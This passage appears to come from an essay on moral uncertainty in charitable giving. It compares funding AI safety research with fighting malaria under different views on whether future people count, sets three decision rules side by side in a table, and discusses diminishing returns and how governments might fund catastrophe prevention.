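A donor who isn't sure whether future people count may not have to settle that question to choose between AI safety and fighting malaria. If $1 billion removes more than about 0.03% of AI risk, both the view that counts only existing people and the view that counts everyone favour AI safety. If it removes less than 0.002% and total risk stays at 20%, both favour fighting malaria. The moral disagreement matters most in between, so finding out whether safety research works may do more to settle the choice than another decade of argument about population ethics. This comparison covers only views that add up years of life, not duties of repair or individual claims.

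Suppose the effect falls in the disputed range, at 0.01%. On average, $1 billion then adds 3.2 million years of life to existing people through AI safety, or 50 million if future people count and risk stays high. The same money spent on malaria adds about 10 million on either view, leaving aside long-run effects. A funder who is 70% confident that only existing people count, and 30% confident that future people count as well, could follow any of three rules:

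| Rule | How the funder divides $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Act on the view that seems most likely | All to malaria |
| Weight each view's result by its probability | All to AI safety (17.2 million years against 10 million) |
| Divide the money in proportion to confidence in each view | $700 million to malaria, $300 million to AI safety |

Acting on the most likely view ignores the other, even when the other is only slightly less likely and has much higher stakes. Weighting by probability takes the stakes into account, but it assumes that a year of life is worth the same on both views. It also almost always favors the view with the largest numbers. By this method, the funder in this example should give everything to AI safety if the chance that future people count is above about 15%. If total risk will fall to 1% after this century, a chance of less than 1% is enough. A funder who distrusts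 tiny probabilities about the facts has reason to distrust them about morality too.

Dividing the money in proportion prevents this, but the shares depend on how the funder counts the views. If the funder splits the belief that only existing people count into two versions and gives each the same weight as the belief that everyone counts, the share for malaria can change without any new argument about malaria. Fixed shares can also prevent useful trades between the views. Someone with a rare talent for AI research might work on safety and give part of their salary to malaria charities, which could satisfy both views better than spending half a career on each.

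A large funder may divide its money even if it has no moral doubts, because returns diminish in each cause. For example, Coefficient Giving expected its original 2026 commitment to GiveWell to bring the value of GiveWell's last grants roughly level with Coefficient Giving's minimum standard. Such comparisons are fairly straightforward within global health, because both organisations can estimate health and income gains. Comparing those gains with a reduction in AI risk raises the disagreement about future people again. A small donor doesn't have this reason to divide a gift, since a few thousand dollars won't noticeably lower the returns in either field.

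Governments also have to justify their choices to people who hold opposing views. Shulman and Thornley think a policy that put the far future first would lose most voters, because it could require much higher taxes and cuts to pensions, medical care and parks. They propose that governments fund whatever prevention of catastrophes is worth its cost to present citizens, and then add as much for future generations as citizens are willing to pay. The additional spending might include shelters that could help survivors rebuild civilisation. People who think malaria is the greater emergency could accept this more easily than a rule that future generations always come first. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis in a rich country mostly counts that country's own citizens, so help for a child in Chad would still depend on how much foreign voters chose to give.
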